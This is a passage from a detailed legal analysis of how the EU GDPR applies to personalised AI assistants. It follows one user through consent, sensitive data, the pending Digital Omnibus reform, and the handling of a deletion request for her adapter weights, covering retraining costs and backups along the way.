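The Court of Justice now has its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, but this case, too, is about copyright, and the judgment may not address weights. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, takes the view that training a language model involves acts of reproduction, but advises the Court to leave the questions about training unanswered. His opinion does not bind the Court. The reasons, given in the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), are that no evidence shows that Google trained on the Hungarian publisher's articles and that training isn't an "online use" of them.

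No court appears to have decided whether a language model's weights are personal data, or whether an adapter for one user is. Everything below about Ines is therefore an inference from the definition, the two rulings and the Board's opinion.

### Ines's own adapter

The provider has to file Ines's adapter under her account to load it when she logs in, so the adapter is tied to an identifiable person. The case that its 4.2 million numbers also relate to her is very strong, even if nobody can extract a single fact from them. The provider made the file to shape the answers she gets, and it shapes them every time she uses the assistant. Either that purpose or that effect would be enough to link the file to her.

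The content probably does too, since the adapters that Wigbels and colleagues trained picked up traces of individual reading habits. The EDPB also names two kinds of model that can never be anonymous. One is a generative model fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to imitate that voice. The other is any model meant to answer questions about a specific person with personal data from its training. If the provider trains the adapter so that the assistant remembers Ines's circumstances, it fits the second description almost word for word.

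The definition of personal data begins with "any information", and the Court has read it broadly, which weakens the argument that weights are instructions to a machine and not "information". A provider could still reply that the Court developed its criteria of content, purpose and effect for things that people write, such as the comments on Banco Popular, and the Court might hesitate to apply them to weights. The Hamburg thesis gives the provider little support, because it fits a model trained on data from millions of people far better than a file trained on one person's data.

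Her epilepsy may put the whole file in a stricter category. The GDPR prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In a case about Meta, the Court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the entire set. Applying this to trained weights extends the ruling beyond collection, but only slightly, because the provider can't separate the diagnosis from the household budget inside an adapter.

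### The same adapter without the account link

Suppose the provider wants to keep old adapters for research. It replaces the account name on each file with a random number and keeps a table that matches numbers to accounts. It is then in the same position as the SRB, and the adapters remain personal data for the provider as long as it has the table.

Deleting the table may not be enough. Ines often asks for help with emails, so her adapter may have learned to sign them with her name, and anyone who loads it could ask for a draft and read the signature. Even if the provider filtered out names before training, it could still identify her by her writing. It would measure how well each stored adapter predicts text it knows to be hers, then pick the best match. The person-specific advantage that Wigbels and colleagues measured, 0.107 nats per token, adds up to about 107 nats over 1,000 tokens,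 which is a large gap. But that measurement came from a smaller model and from web pages that people had read, and the advantage varied from person to person, so a search through a million adapters would also turn up false matches.

The search would take roughly half a day on one high-end AI chip, assuming a model with 8 billion weights and 1,000 tokens scored with each of a million adapters. Such a model needs about 16 billion operations per token, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ for the whole search. That is hardly a disproportionate effort in time, cost and labour. A provider that claims its unlabelled adapters are anonymous should at least have run this search and failed to identify anyone. The EDPB warns, however, that surviving an attack is evidence of resistance only to that attack.

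The answer may be different for a contractor that receives the unlabelled file. Chiara concludes from the judgment that coded data is not personal data for a recipient if four conditions hold: the controller's safeguards work, the recipient cannot undo them, it cannot identify the person in some other way, and it does not pass the data on to somebody who can. A storage company that holds the adapter but has no access to the base model could meet all four, because the adapter produces no output on its own. If the base model is public, the contractor can load the adapter and query the model, so it has a much weaker case that the file is not personal data.

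The GDPR may still apply to a recipient that can't identify anyone. Chiara points out that a contractor acting on the controller's behalf could be judged from the controller's point of view, a question the Court did not decide. When the provider collects Ines's data, it has to tell her who may receive it, whether or not the file will be personal data for the recipient.

### The team adapter

The team adapter has no account name that identifies Ines, so whether it counts as her personal data depends more on what people can extract from it. The file is 8.4 megabytes for 40 people, or about 210 kilobytes per person, which is the size of about 35,000 words of plain text. Weights don't store text that efficiently, but the file is still large enough to hold a fact about Ines.

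The Board accepts that a model open only to employees may need less testing than a public one, because fewer people can attack it. That is less reassuring for this adapter, because the people with access are Ines's colleagues, who know her name, her projects and the week she was off sick. They could tell that an answer such as "she can't drive to the client because of her seizures" was about her, even if a stranger couldn't. They could also get that answer by asking an ordinary question, without a technical attack.

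The team's purpose for the adapter also matters. If people use it to look up who agreed what with which supplier, it exists partly to provide personal data from its training, so under the Board's opinion it can't be anonymous. If the provider removed names before training and trained it only to write in the house style, the provider has a credible argument that it is anonymous, but would need to support that with tests.

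Most team adapters will probably count as personal data, because names and decisions make them useful. But someone still has to examine the adapter itself to establish whether it contains anything about Ines in particular. In *Models in the dark*, Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) stress that nobody can infer a model's contents from its training data, because training may leave no trace of some records and the model may produce information that wasn't in the data.

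Graßhoff and colleagues report that the CNIL, the French data protection authority, believes controllers generally can't identify a particular person within a model today, and may be able to refuse a request if they demonstrate this. The researchers warn that this exemption would be a dangerous loophole if authorities read it too broadly. The argument is less convincing for a team of 40, because the controller has a list of the members and can ask the model about each of them. It fails for Ines's own adapter, because the account name on the file identifies her.

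### The component trained on all users

The component shared by all users is the hardest case, and here the Hamburg authority's conclusion might be right. Divided among a million users, 8.4 megabytes is 8.4 bytes each, about enough to store one short word such as "epilepsy". The component can't hold a profile of every user, so it must mostly learn what many conversations have in common. Small adapters also tend to leak less than fully fine-tuned models.

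But an average is weak evidence about any one person, and the Board's test applies to every person in the training data. Training doesn't divide the space equally, so a user who pasted the same letter, with name and address, into hundreds of conversations could take up far more than 8.4 bytes. One such user would be enough to make the component personal data. That user could then demand erasure, while the provider might still be able to show that nothing about Ines was left to erase.

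A provider that claims the component is anonymous therefore has to produce evidence. The Board lists the ratio of training data to parameters and tests such as membership inference among the things an authority may look at, and it singles out privacy-preserving techniques such as differential privacy as crucial. The provider would have a good claim if it trained the component with a small, properly accounted privacy budget for each user. Without such protection, the claim would be weak if the provider had run only a few tests, even if none of them had found anything.

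A claim of anonymity also applies only to the version the provider examined. Graßhoff and colleagues point out that a continually learning model never reaches a final state, and that each version depends on its predecessors and so, implicitly, on all earlier training data. If the provider updates the component every night, it needs grounds to believe that each new version is anonymous too. Differential privacy can provide those grounds until the privacy budget runs out. A provider that relies on tests alone would have to repeat them every night, and treating the component as personal data from the start would be safer.

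## Getting consent and handling its withdrawal

Before the provider trains anything on Ines's conversations, it needs a legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR. This holds even if the trained component turns out to be anonymous, because the conversations themselves are personal data. Three of the six grounds could fit: consent, performance of a contract, and legitimate interest. The provider's choice largely determines how Ines can later get her data out.

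### Three grounds and three ways out

Consent gives Ines the most control. She gives it by a clear act and can withdraw it at any time without explaining why. If she withdraws it, the provider has to delete whatever it held based on her consent, unless it has another legal ground for keeping it.

The contract ground covers only what the provider needs to deliver the service Ines signed up for. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), a 2023 case about Facebook combining its users' data from many sources, the Court of Justice held that the processing must be "objectively indispensable" to the service. The Court doubted that personalised content met that test, since Meta could offer a social network without it. Similarly, an assistant could keep text notes instead of training weights, so the provider will struggle to show that Ines's adapter is indispensable. It would have a better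 argument if the adapter were the product, as with a "digital twin" that imitates its owner. Even then, the contract wouldn't cover training the component shared by all users, because that isn't a service to Ines.

Legitimate interest doesn't require her agreement, but the provider has more to prove. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), adopted in final form in November, set three conditions. The provider must pursue a lawful, clearly stated and present interest. It must have no less intrusive means that would reasonably work as well. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the provider's interest. The provider must document this assessment before training starts. The Board adds that legitimate interest is neither a last resort nor a default for when a company finds consent inconvenient.

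The condition about less intrusive means is the difficult one for a per-user adapter to meet. Text notes are less intrusive because Ines can read and correct them, so the provider needs evidence that notes work less well. That evidence is limited so far. For shared models, Meta relied on legitimate interests to train AI on adults' public posts, and in May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop it, though only in summary proceedings.

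| Ground | What the provider must show | How Ines gets out | What happens to her adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | She agreed to this purpose by a clear act | She withdraws, with no reason needed | The provider deletes it, unless another ground covers it |
| Contract | It can't deliver the agreed service without the training | She cancels the service | The provider deletes it once it no longer needs it |
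| Legitimate interest | The training is necessary and her interests don't outweigh it | She objects because of her particular situation | The provider deletes it, unless it proves compelling grounds that override hers |

The provider probably has no compelling reason to keep Ines's own adapter against her will, since it made the adapter for her benefit. It has more arguments for keeping the shared component, such as the cost of retraining and the effect on a million other users.

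### What a valid request for consent has to say

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, so silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. If Ines can switch training on with one tap, the provider can't make her write to customer support to switch it off.

Consent is "freely given" only if the user can refuse without being worse off. In the Meta case, the Court held that users must be able to refuse processing the service doesn't need without giving up the service altogether, and that the company must offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The provider's text notes already serve as that alternative. Consent is harder to rely on for the team adapter if the employer is the controller, because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. The employer would probably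 have to rely on legitimate interest instead.

"Specific" means one purpose per request. Adapting Ines's own copy and improving the model for everyone are different purposes with different beneficiaries and different prospects of deletion, so each needs its own switch. A request that met these standards might read as follows, with both boxes empty at the start:

> [Company name and contact details] would like to train a small file of model weights on your conversations, so that the assistant adapts to you. Only your account will use this file.
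>
> We will train it each night on what you write and on the assistant's replies, starting today. We will not use earlier chats, uploaded files or connected apps.
>
> Your conversations may reveal things about your health, beliefs, politics or sex life, even if you never mention them directly. The file may pick these up. You can't read the file or remove a single fact from it, but you can ask us to train a new one without certain conversations.
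>
> If you say no, the assistant will keep using written notes, which you can read and edit.
>
> You can change your mind on this screen at any time. "Stop learning" ends the training, but the assistant will keep using the file. "Delete" ends both, and we will erase the file and all saved copies within [number] days.
>
> ☐ Train a file for me, including on what my conversations reveal about my health, beliefs and private life.
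>
> ☐ Also use my conversations to train the part of the model that everyone uses. If you withdraw this, we will stop using your conversations in new training and, by [date], replace the versions already trained on them.

Most providers would want to leave out the last sentence. But a provider that can't remove Ines's data from the shared component, by retraining or some other method, can't honour her withdrawal and shouldn't ask for her consent as though it could. It would do better to keep her conversations out of that component.

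The draft also limits what a user's consent covers. Ines agreed only to the use of her chats with the assistant, so the provider has to ask again if it later wants to train on her inbox.

### Health and beliefs that the model infers

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Neither a contract nor a legitimate interest is an exception. The realistic exception for a commercial assistant is explicit consent, so the first box in the draft names these subjects.

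Ines told the assistant about her epilepsy, but the prohibition also covers sensitive facts that someone could deduce from other information. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), the head of a publicly funded body in Lithuania refused to file a declaration of interests that the ethics commission would have put online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. A name isn't sensitive in itself, but the Court held that the prohibition applied because readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from it. In the Meta case, the Court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the deduction is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it.

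A keyword filter therefore doesn't help much. Suppose the provider removes every sentence containing "epilepsy" before training. In her other messages, Ines still asks for reminders to take lamotrigine, concerts without strobe lights, and train connections to places where most people would drive. An adapter trained on those messages may learn to suggest trains and quiet venues, and someone who saw the suggestions could guess that she has epilepsy.

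Taken literally, the rule in *OT* would make almost every long chat history sensitive, since a grocery list can hint at a religion and a budget can hint at an illness. The Court hasn't said how weak a hint can be and still count. According to VinciWorks' *AI delayed, GDPR dismantled and big tech wins big*, an earlier draft of the European Commission's current GDPR reform would have restricted the sensitive categories to data that directly reveals a trait, but the Commission dropped this from its final proposal. It is safest for a provider to assume that every per-user adapter contains sensitive data.

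### Other people in the user's messages

Ines writes to the assistant about her sister's miscarriage and a colleague's drinking. Neither the sister nor the colleague has consented, and Ines can't consent for them. The GDPR exempts her purely personal activities, so she is free to write such messages, but the exemption doesn't cover the company that processes them.

For ordinary facts about other people, such as a friend's birthday, the provider can try to rely on legitimate interest. It should also tell these people that it has their data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It can usually argue that this exception applies because it has no way to contact them.

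The miscarriage is the main problem, because it is health data and no exception clearly fits. In *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a 2019 case about links to web pages that contained sensitive data, the Court of Justice held that the prohibition on processing such data applies to a search engine only within its responsibilities and capabilities, in effect once somebody asks for a link to be removed. The Cologne court applied similar reasoning to other people's data in Meta's training set. A provider of adapters could argue the same, but its position is weaker because it would be training an adapter on something told in confidence, whereas a search engine links to what others have published.

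It can reduce the problem by screening out passages about other people's health before training, though this has the same limits as any filter. It can also train the adapter mainly on how Ines likes her answers written and keep facts about her family in text notes, where it can find and delete them if her sister complains.

### Children

If a provider relies on consent for an online service offered directly to children, the GDPR lets children consent for themselves from age 16, or from a lower age set by a member state, which can't be below 13. For younger children, a parent has to give or authorise consent, and the provider has to make reasonable efforts to check that they did. Relying on legitimate interest instead of consent is also harder, because the law gives particular weight to children's interests when weighing them against a company's.

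People also have a separate ground for demanding that an online service delete data it collected from them as children, even if they ask as adults. This is hard to apply to an adapter because the provider can't separate what it learned at different ages inside one file. For example, someone who started using the assistant at 14 and is now 25 may want to keep a decade of learned habits but delete what the adapter learned while they were at school. A simple remedy is to start a new adapter when the user turns 18 and let them choose whether to keep the old one.

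### What withdrawal stops

Suppose Ines consents to nightly training in January and withdraws her consent in September. Under Article 7 of the GDPR, withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, so the eight months of training remain lawful, as do the emails the assistant drafted for her in that time. The provider has to stop collecting her conversations for training and cancel that night's run.

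If the adapter is personal data, the provider also has no legal ground for storing or using it after Ines withdraws her consent, though this is less obvious. The GDPR's definition of processing includes storage and use, so leaving the adapter on a disk is processing, and so is each loading of it by the server. Each act needs a ground on the day it happens. A provider might argue that Ines consented to training, that the training is over, and that the finished file is just part of its software. No court has applied the definition to weights, but the need for a current ground follows directly from it once one accepts that the file relates to her.

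If a provider relied on consent, it cannot switch to legitimate interest when the user withdraws that consent. The EDPB rejected such a switch in its 2020 guidelines on consent, because people have to know from the start which legal ground a company relies on. A provider could decide in advance to rely on consent for training the adapter and on the contract for using it, but this does not work if the adapter contains health data.

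A user who taps "off" may be withdrawing consent to further training without wanting the file deleted. Ines, for example, may be about to discuss a divorce and want the assistant to keep what it already knows but learn nothing new. The draft request has two buttons for this reason. With a single switch, the provider would have to guess whether she also wanted the file deleted, and a wrong guess would either destroy a file she values or retain one she wanted gone.

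The same reasoning applies to the shared component if it holds personal data about her and consent was the only legal ground for using that data. The provider couldn't lawfully keep serving that version to a million people just because training was finished.

### What the large providers do

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't offer per-user adapters, so their policies concern shared models. The consumer terms they published in 2025 show how far actual practice is from the draft above.

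OpenAI's setting for using chats in training is on by default. Turning it off keeps new conversations out of training, but OpenAI doesn't promise to remove old ones from existing models. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days. Google's equivalent setting is on by default for adults, and Google deletes activity after 18 months unless the user chooses otherwise. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deletes it. With the setting off, Google still stores chats for up to 72 hours.

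In autumn 2025, Anthropic asked its users whether it could train on their chats, with the switch already set to "on". It keeps chats for up to five years if the user agrees and for 30 days otherwise. It is also the most explicit about what happens when a user later opts out. It stops using their chats in future training, but the data stays in training runs that have already begun and in models it has already trained.

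A setting that is on by default can't produce valid consent in the EU. At most, it gives users an easy way to object, which fits legitimate interest, the legal ground OpenAI cites for training in its European privacy policy. Using this approach for per-user adapters would be a mistake because they are so likely to contain health data.

### The pending reform

The EU may soon state in the GDPR that legitimate interest can justify using personal data for AI. The Commission proposed this in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026 that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, explicitly opposed the new article, while the EU's data protection authorities favoured it provided it came with safeguards. The Council's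 position later shifted, and subsequent drafts mentioned the idea only in a recital, an explanatory passage in the preamble. In September, companies protested in IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that a recital gave them too little certainty and that member states might interpret it differently.

The Irish government, which then chaired the Council, put the article back, and on 21 October the Council adopted a negotiating position that includes it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes its main provisions:

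- A new Article 88bis allows companies to process personal data for developing and operating AI on the basis of a legitimate interest. They still have to weigh that interest against those of the people concerned.
- Safeguards and the right to object apply to all processing for AI, whichever legal ground a company uses.
- Sensitive data may be present in training data only incidentally and as a residue, and companies may not collect it on purpose. A company that finds such data has to delete it. If that is technically impossible, it has to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.
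- The wording of the definition of personal data stays the same, with new rules on when coded data counts as personal for a recipient.

Ministers presented the package as a way to help business without lowering standards. Ireland's Europe minister, Thomas Byrne, expects it to "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation", as quoted by White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The best practical argument for the AI article comes from the law firm Noerr, whose *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* describes reliance on consent for AI training as barely workable and supports legitimate interest with a right to object. This is persuasive for a model trained on text from the web, since nobody can ask everyone who appears in that text. It is much less persuasive for an assistant whose users log in every day and can answer a question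 on the screen.

The Austrian privacy group noyb, led by Max Schrems, calls the plan "digital expropriation". It argues in *AI* (2026) that the article would in effect presume that a company's interest prevails, even for people who have never been its customers and for chats they wrote decades ago. It also dismisses the safeguards as empty because they refer to rights and duties that already exist.

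Both objections are partly right. The balancing test formally remains, so processing wouldn't automatically be lawful, contrary to noyb's claim. But a law that singles out AI as a legitimate interest will make it harder for a regulator to rule against a company. The right to object already exists for processing based on legitimate interest, but not for processing under a contract, so Ines would gain a right there if Cornelißen's reading is correct.

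Children may lose the exclusion the Commission gave them. The European teachers' unions complained in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that the September draft had dropped it, along with protections on transparency, data minimisation and the right to object. The Council restored the right to object in October, but the exclusion seems not to have returned to the article, since noyb found only references to existing duties there.

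Some of the people who would apply the new rules are unconvinced too. Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reports that 64 percent of 114 senior compliance professionals surveyed in Ireland's financial sector oppose letting organisations use personal data for AI without prior consent. The sample is small and from one industry, but the respondents' employers stand to save work under the new rules.

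The reform would change little for Ines's own adapter. The provider trains it to help the assistant remember her circumstances, including her epilepsy, so the diagnosis is hardly incidental. A draft from May 2026 went further. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, the exception for sensitive data would not have covered data collected through prompts when a company develops AI. If the final law contains that rule, the exception won't cover conversations with an assistant, and the provider will still need her explicit consent. The reform would affect the shared component more, because the provider would have a firmer legal basis for training it on her less sensitive chats and could leave it to her to object.

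None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), though Germany's complaints were largely about cookies and trade secrets. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate only after that. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) quotes one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, the social democrat Marina Kaljurand, as ruling out any compromise on data protection, while the other, the conservative Aura Salla, wants "a real deregulation agenda". They had more than 1,500 amendments to work through.

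## Answering a deletion request

On 1 October Ines writes to the provider: "Delete everything you have learned about me." The GDPR does not require a particular form for such a request, so a message in the chat window is as valid as a letter. The provider has to determine whether she has a right to deletion, find every copy of her data, and tell her what it did.

### The procedure

Identifying Ines is easy because she writes from her own account. The provider then checks her request against the six grounds in Article 17:

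- The controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose.
- The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal ground.
- The person objects successfully, or objects to direct marketing.
- The controller processed the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law requires the controller to delete the data.
- An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

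Only one ground needs to apply. The second ground applies here because the provider trained Ines's adapter with her consent and her message withdraws that consent. If the original consent request was defective, the fourth ground applies too.

A controller may keep data under five exceptions: for freedom of expression and information; for a legal obligation or public task under EU or national law; for public health; for legal claims; or for archiving, research or statistics that deletion would make impossible or seriously impair. These give the provider little basis for keeping an adapter. Tax law may require it to keep Ines's invoices, but not an adapter trained to match how she writes emails. If it keeps adapters for research, it would have to show that deleting one in a million of them would seriously impair the work.

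Companies often get this step wrong. In 2025, 32 European authorities questioned 764 organisations about deletion requests. The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports that some organisations applied an exception automatically, without assessing the individual case.

The provider must delete "without undue delay" and tell Ines within one month, by 1 November, what it has done. It can take two more months if the request is complex or it has received many requests, but it must tell her so within the first month. The month is an upper limit, so a provider that can delete an adapter in seconds has no good reason to keep loading it for four weeks.

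Article 19 also requires the provider to tell every recipient of the data, such as a contractor that stores adapters, about the deletion, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The provider must tell Ines who the recipients are if she asks. Article 17(2) requires a controller that has made the data public to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers about the deletion request. That would matter if a company published a model trained on its users' data. Graßhoff and colleagues point out that people have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times, and nobody could contact them all.

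The provider bears most of the burden of proof. It has to demonstrate any claim that it can't identify Ines in a model, that her request is excessive, or that compelling grounds override her objection. If it refuses any part of the request, it has to explain why and tell her that she can complain to the authority or go to court. The maximum fine is 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though the examples in the EDPB report are far smaller. A Dutch recruitment company paid 6,000 euros for ignoring requests, and a Finnish court cut a parking company's fine from 75,000 to 70,000 euros.

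### What the case law adds

The leading rulings on erasure deal with search results, phone directories, welfare payments and a bank. None concerns model weights, so they bear on adapters only by analogy.

The right became famous through *Google Spain* (C-131/12), decided in 2014 under the GDPR's predecessor. Serdaroglu (2025), in *From Search Engines to Large Language Models*, recounts how Mario Costeja González complained that a search for his name still turned up old newspaper notices about the auction of his home over social security debts. The newspaper could keep the notices, but Google had to remove the links. A company that processes data for its own purposes has its own duty to delete, even if the source lawfully remains online. So Ines's provider can't defend keeping the adapter because the underlying chats are still lawfully in her account. The Court also held that a search engine's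 economic interest alone can't justify interfering with privacy this way, which matters for the argument about cost below.

*Google v CNIL* (C-507/17, 2019) limited the reach of that duty. The Court held that EU law requires Google to remove links from its European versions and to discourage European users from getting around this, but does not require it to remove them worldwide. The case is a poor analogy for a provider that wants to keep a copy of Ines's adapter on an American server, because the Court was weighing privacy against other countries' views on public access to information, and the public has no claim to see Ines's private file.

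In *TU and RE v Google* (C-460/20, 2022), two managers of investment companies wanted Google to remove links to articles they called false. The Court held that the managers had to show that the articles were manifestly inaccurate, but only with evidence they could reasonably be expected to find. They didn't need a court judgment first. A provider could cite this case to ask Ines for some evidence that a shared model reveals her data. It couldn't reasonably ask her to prove what is in her own adapter, since only the provider has the file.

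*Proximus* (C-129/21, 2022) is the most useful ruling for engineers. A Belgian phone subscriber asked the directory publisher Proximus to stop listing him. Proximus complied, but an automatic update from his phone company later restored the listing. The Court treated his request as both a withdrawal of consent and a demand for erasure. It held that Proximus had to inform the phone company that supplied his data, and the other directories that had received it, of the withdrawal. When several companies rely on the same consent, a person can withdraw it by telling any one of them. Ines's adapter can come back the same way if the provider deletes the file but leaves her on the list for the nightly training job.

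A data protection authority can order the deletion of unlawfully processed data even if nobody affected has requested it, as the EU Court of Justice confirmed in case C-46/23 (2024). During the pandemic, the Budapest district of Újpest had collected data from other public bodies to find out which residents qualified for aid. Hungary's data protection authority ordered it to delete the data of eligible people who had never applied. Similarly, if a provider trained a million adapters relying on invalid consent, an authority could order it to delete all of them, including those that users want to keep.

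The Court of Justice held in *Quirin Privatbank* (C-655/23, 2025) that Article 17 does not prohibit future processing. The law firm E+H's *Article 17 GDPR and Injunctive Relief* explains that the Court read the article as covering only data a company has already processed. Some German and Austrian courts had read it more broadly, reasoning that deletion achieves little if the company can start again the next day. McCann FitzGerald's *Signposts From Luxembourg* (2026) notes that national law may still allow an injunction. Withdrawing her consent protects Ines against new training, so the provider should record her message as both a deletion request and a withdrawal of consent.

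### The dispute over retraining

Lawyers disagree about whether Ines can also demand that the provider retrain the team adapter and the component for all users without her data.

In a passage from *Algorithms that forget* (2023) that Graßhoff and colleagues quote, Juliussen, Rui and Johansen argue that Article 17 provides a legal basis for demanding full retraining, because it is the only unlearning method with a proven guarantee. Their premise is slightly too strong, since some methods with a guarantee retrain only part of a model. Meeting the demand therefore takes less computation, which if anything makes the demand easier to defend.

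The French authority, the CNIL, is more lenient. Its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) calls retraining the most effective remedy but allows a controller to weigh the cost against the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure would do. For example, the developer of a large language model trained on public sources may in principle refuse a public figure's removal request because retraining costs so much. But if an insurance company's model reveals the financial settlement of a customer's claim, the company must in principle offer a solution.

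The wording of the GDPR favours Juliussen and colleagues. Cost isn't among the five exceptions to the right to erasure. Article 17(2) does take cost into account in the duty to inform others about published data, and Article 19 excuses controllers from notifying recipients if that would take disproportionate effort. The legislators evidently considered cost and allowed for it only in the duties to inform. The CNIL derives its balancing test mainly from the right to object, which lets a controller argue that it has compelling grounds to continue processing. Withdrawing consent doesn't trigger that test, so it is doubtful that the public-figure example would apply to Ines.

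The best argument for the CNIL's position is that the GDPR's preamble requires data protection to be balanced against other fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business. A court may well hesitate to make a company spend millions over one sentence that nobody can extract. Companies already act on this expectation. *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, published by the IAPP, the professional association for privacy staff, defends leaving trained models as they are but concedes that the position is untested in enforcement.

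The strength of the cost defence depends on which weights are at issue. Suppose each user has written 500,000 tokens and the provider trains on them three times. Training an adapter on a base model with 8 billion frozen weights takes about 32 billion operations per token. Training the base model itself takes about 48 billion, because all of its weights change. A high-end AI chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice and rents for around three dollars an hour.

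| What the provider retrains | Training text | Time on one chip | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines's adapter | 500,000 tokens, three passes | 2 minutes | 10 cents |
| Team adapter, 40 people | 20 million tokens, three passes | 80 minutes | $4 |
| Component for all users | 500 billion tokens, three passes | 33,000 hours | $100,000 |
| Base model | 15 trillion tokens, one pass | 500,000 hours | $1.5 million |

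These figures leave out staff, testing and failed runs, but the differences between them are so large that the omissions hardly matter. A provider can't seriously object to a cost of ten cents, or to the cost for the team adapter, even if the team's documents multiply it by ten.

Retraining the component that serves everyone would cost $100,000, which is a lot for one request. Replacing it could also mean retraining the million private adapters built on top of it, for another $100,000. However, the CNIL allows a controller to collect requests and retrain periodically. With a hundred chips, the two rounds of training would together take about four weeks, so a provider that started a run every two months could meet the three-month limit even for someone who just missed the previous run. At $200,000 for a million users, each run would cost 20 cents per user. A company that chose to train on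 everyone's conversations would struggle to call this disproportionate. Disproportionate cost is a much better defence for the base model, particularly for the largest models, which cost many times more than this one to train.

### Filters as a fallback

The CNIL recommends filtering the system's outputs until the next training run, or if retraining is disproportionate. The controller has to show that the filter works and that people can't get around it. The CNIL prefers a general rule, such as replacing any personal details that a model isn't meant to produce, over a list of people who asked for deletion. A list can reveal the people it protects. If the assistant answers questions about 39 team members and refuses only those about Ines, her colleagues will notice.

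A filter leaves the data in the weights, as the CNIL acknowledges. Graßhoff and colleagues note that people have repeatedly circumvented such filters, and they see little role for them except as an emergency measure.

A pending case about a church register could make it harder to claim that a filter counts as erasure. A Belgian man asked the Diocese of Ghent to delete all mention of him, and the diocese crossed out his baptism entry but left it legible. In October 2026 Advocate General Laila Medina advised the Court of Justice that this isn't erasure under the GDPR (Rijo, 2026, *EU court adviser says Diocese of Ghent may have to erase...*). Her opinion doesn't bind the judges. The comparison is imperfect because anyone who opens the register can read the entry, whereas a good filter hides the data from ordinary users, though not from an employee or a thief who runs the weights without the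 filter.

Under Medina's opinion (CJEU, *Abogada General Medina*, 2026), the diocese may keep the entry only if it shows compelling grounds, and the national court has to consider the man's reasons and how a refusal would affect him. Sending every user who asks for deletion the same letter about the cost of retraining wouldn't meet that standard.

### The inventory for one user

Ines asked the provider to delete everything, so it has to delete more than the adapter, and the order matters. If the provider deletes the adapter while the nightly job is still running, the job may recreate it. If it deletes the chats first, it loses the IDs it needs to find the training examples made from those chats.

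It therefore begins by cancelling all training on her account, taking the adapter out of service, and listing every copy. Then it works through the list:

| Step | Item | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adapter | Deletes the current file and any full-sized model into which it merged the adapter |
| 2 | Caches | Clears copies in server memory, stored attention caches from her prompts, and search indexes of her chats |
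| 3 | Old checkpoints | Deletes every earlier version, including copies that engineers made for tests |
| 4 | Training pairs | Deletes examples made from her chats, in her own training set and in those for shared weights |
| 5 | Text memories | Deletes saved notes and automatic summaries |
| 6 | Raw chats | Deletes the conversations, uploaded files and feedback ratings |
| 7 | Backups | Lets them expire on a fixed schedule and repeats the deletion if it ever restores one |
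| 8 | Shared components | Retrains them without her data by a set date and filters outputs until then |

Training pairs are easy to overlook because they usually sit in a different system from the chats. If they aren't deleted, the next version of the shared component will learn from them. A forgotten checkpoint is just as bad, because an engineer who restores it after a faulty update brings back the user's data.

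Half of the authorities in the EDPB survey had concerns about backups, and many organisations had no procedure beyond waiting for the next backup to overwrite the last. The Board accepts that altering a backup isn't always advisable, but in that case it expects the organisation to keep a record of deletion requests and apply them to any system it restores. The provider should keep that record as a list of file numbers, because an entry such as "Ines, epilepsy, deleted" would retain the information she asked to have deleted.

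A neater solution is to encrypt each user's files with a separate key and store the keys elsewhere. The provider can then destroy Ines's key to make every backup copy of her files unreadable at once, but it still has to ensure that no backup contains the key.

Some organisations anonymise data instead of deleting it, and the EDPB found that several had only masked part of a record or replaced a name with a code. A provider that strips the account name from Ines's adapter and moves the file to a research archive would make the same mistake, because her writing style could still identify her.

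Ines's employer may be the controller for the team adapter, in which case the provider has to pass her request on and follow the employer's instructions. The employer would probably rely on legitimate interest, so it can argue for keeping the adapter, but a $4 bill wouldn't be enough to justify that. Ines's messages are also mixed with documents that her colleagues wrote about shared projects. She can ask the employer to remove her personal data from those documents, but she isn't entitled to have every project file deleted.

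When the provider replies to Ines, it should state separately what it did with her stored data and with each set of weights. The CNIL recommends this particularly when the stored data has been deleted but a trained model doesn't yet reflect the deletion. For example, the provider could write, "We deleted your adapter on 2 October and will replace the shared component by 15 December," because "We have deleted your data" would be false until the shared component is replaced.

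### "Forget my divorce, keep the rest"

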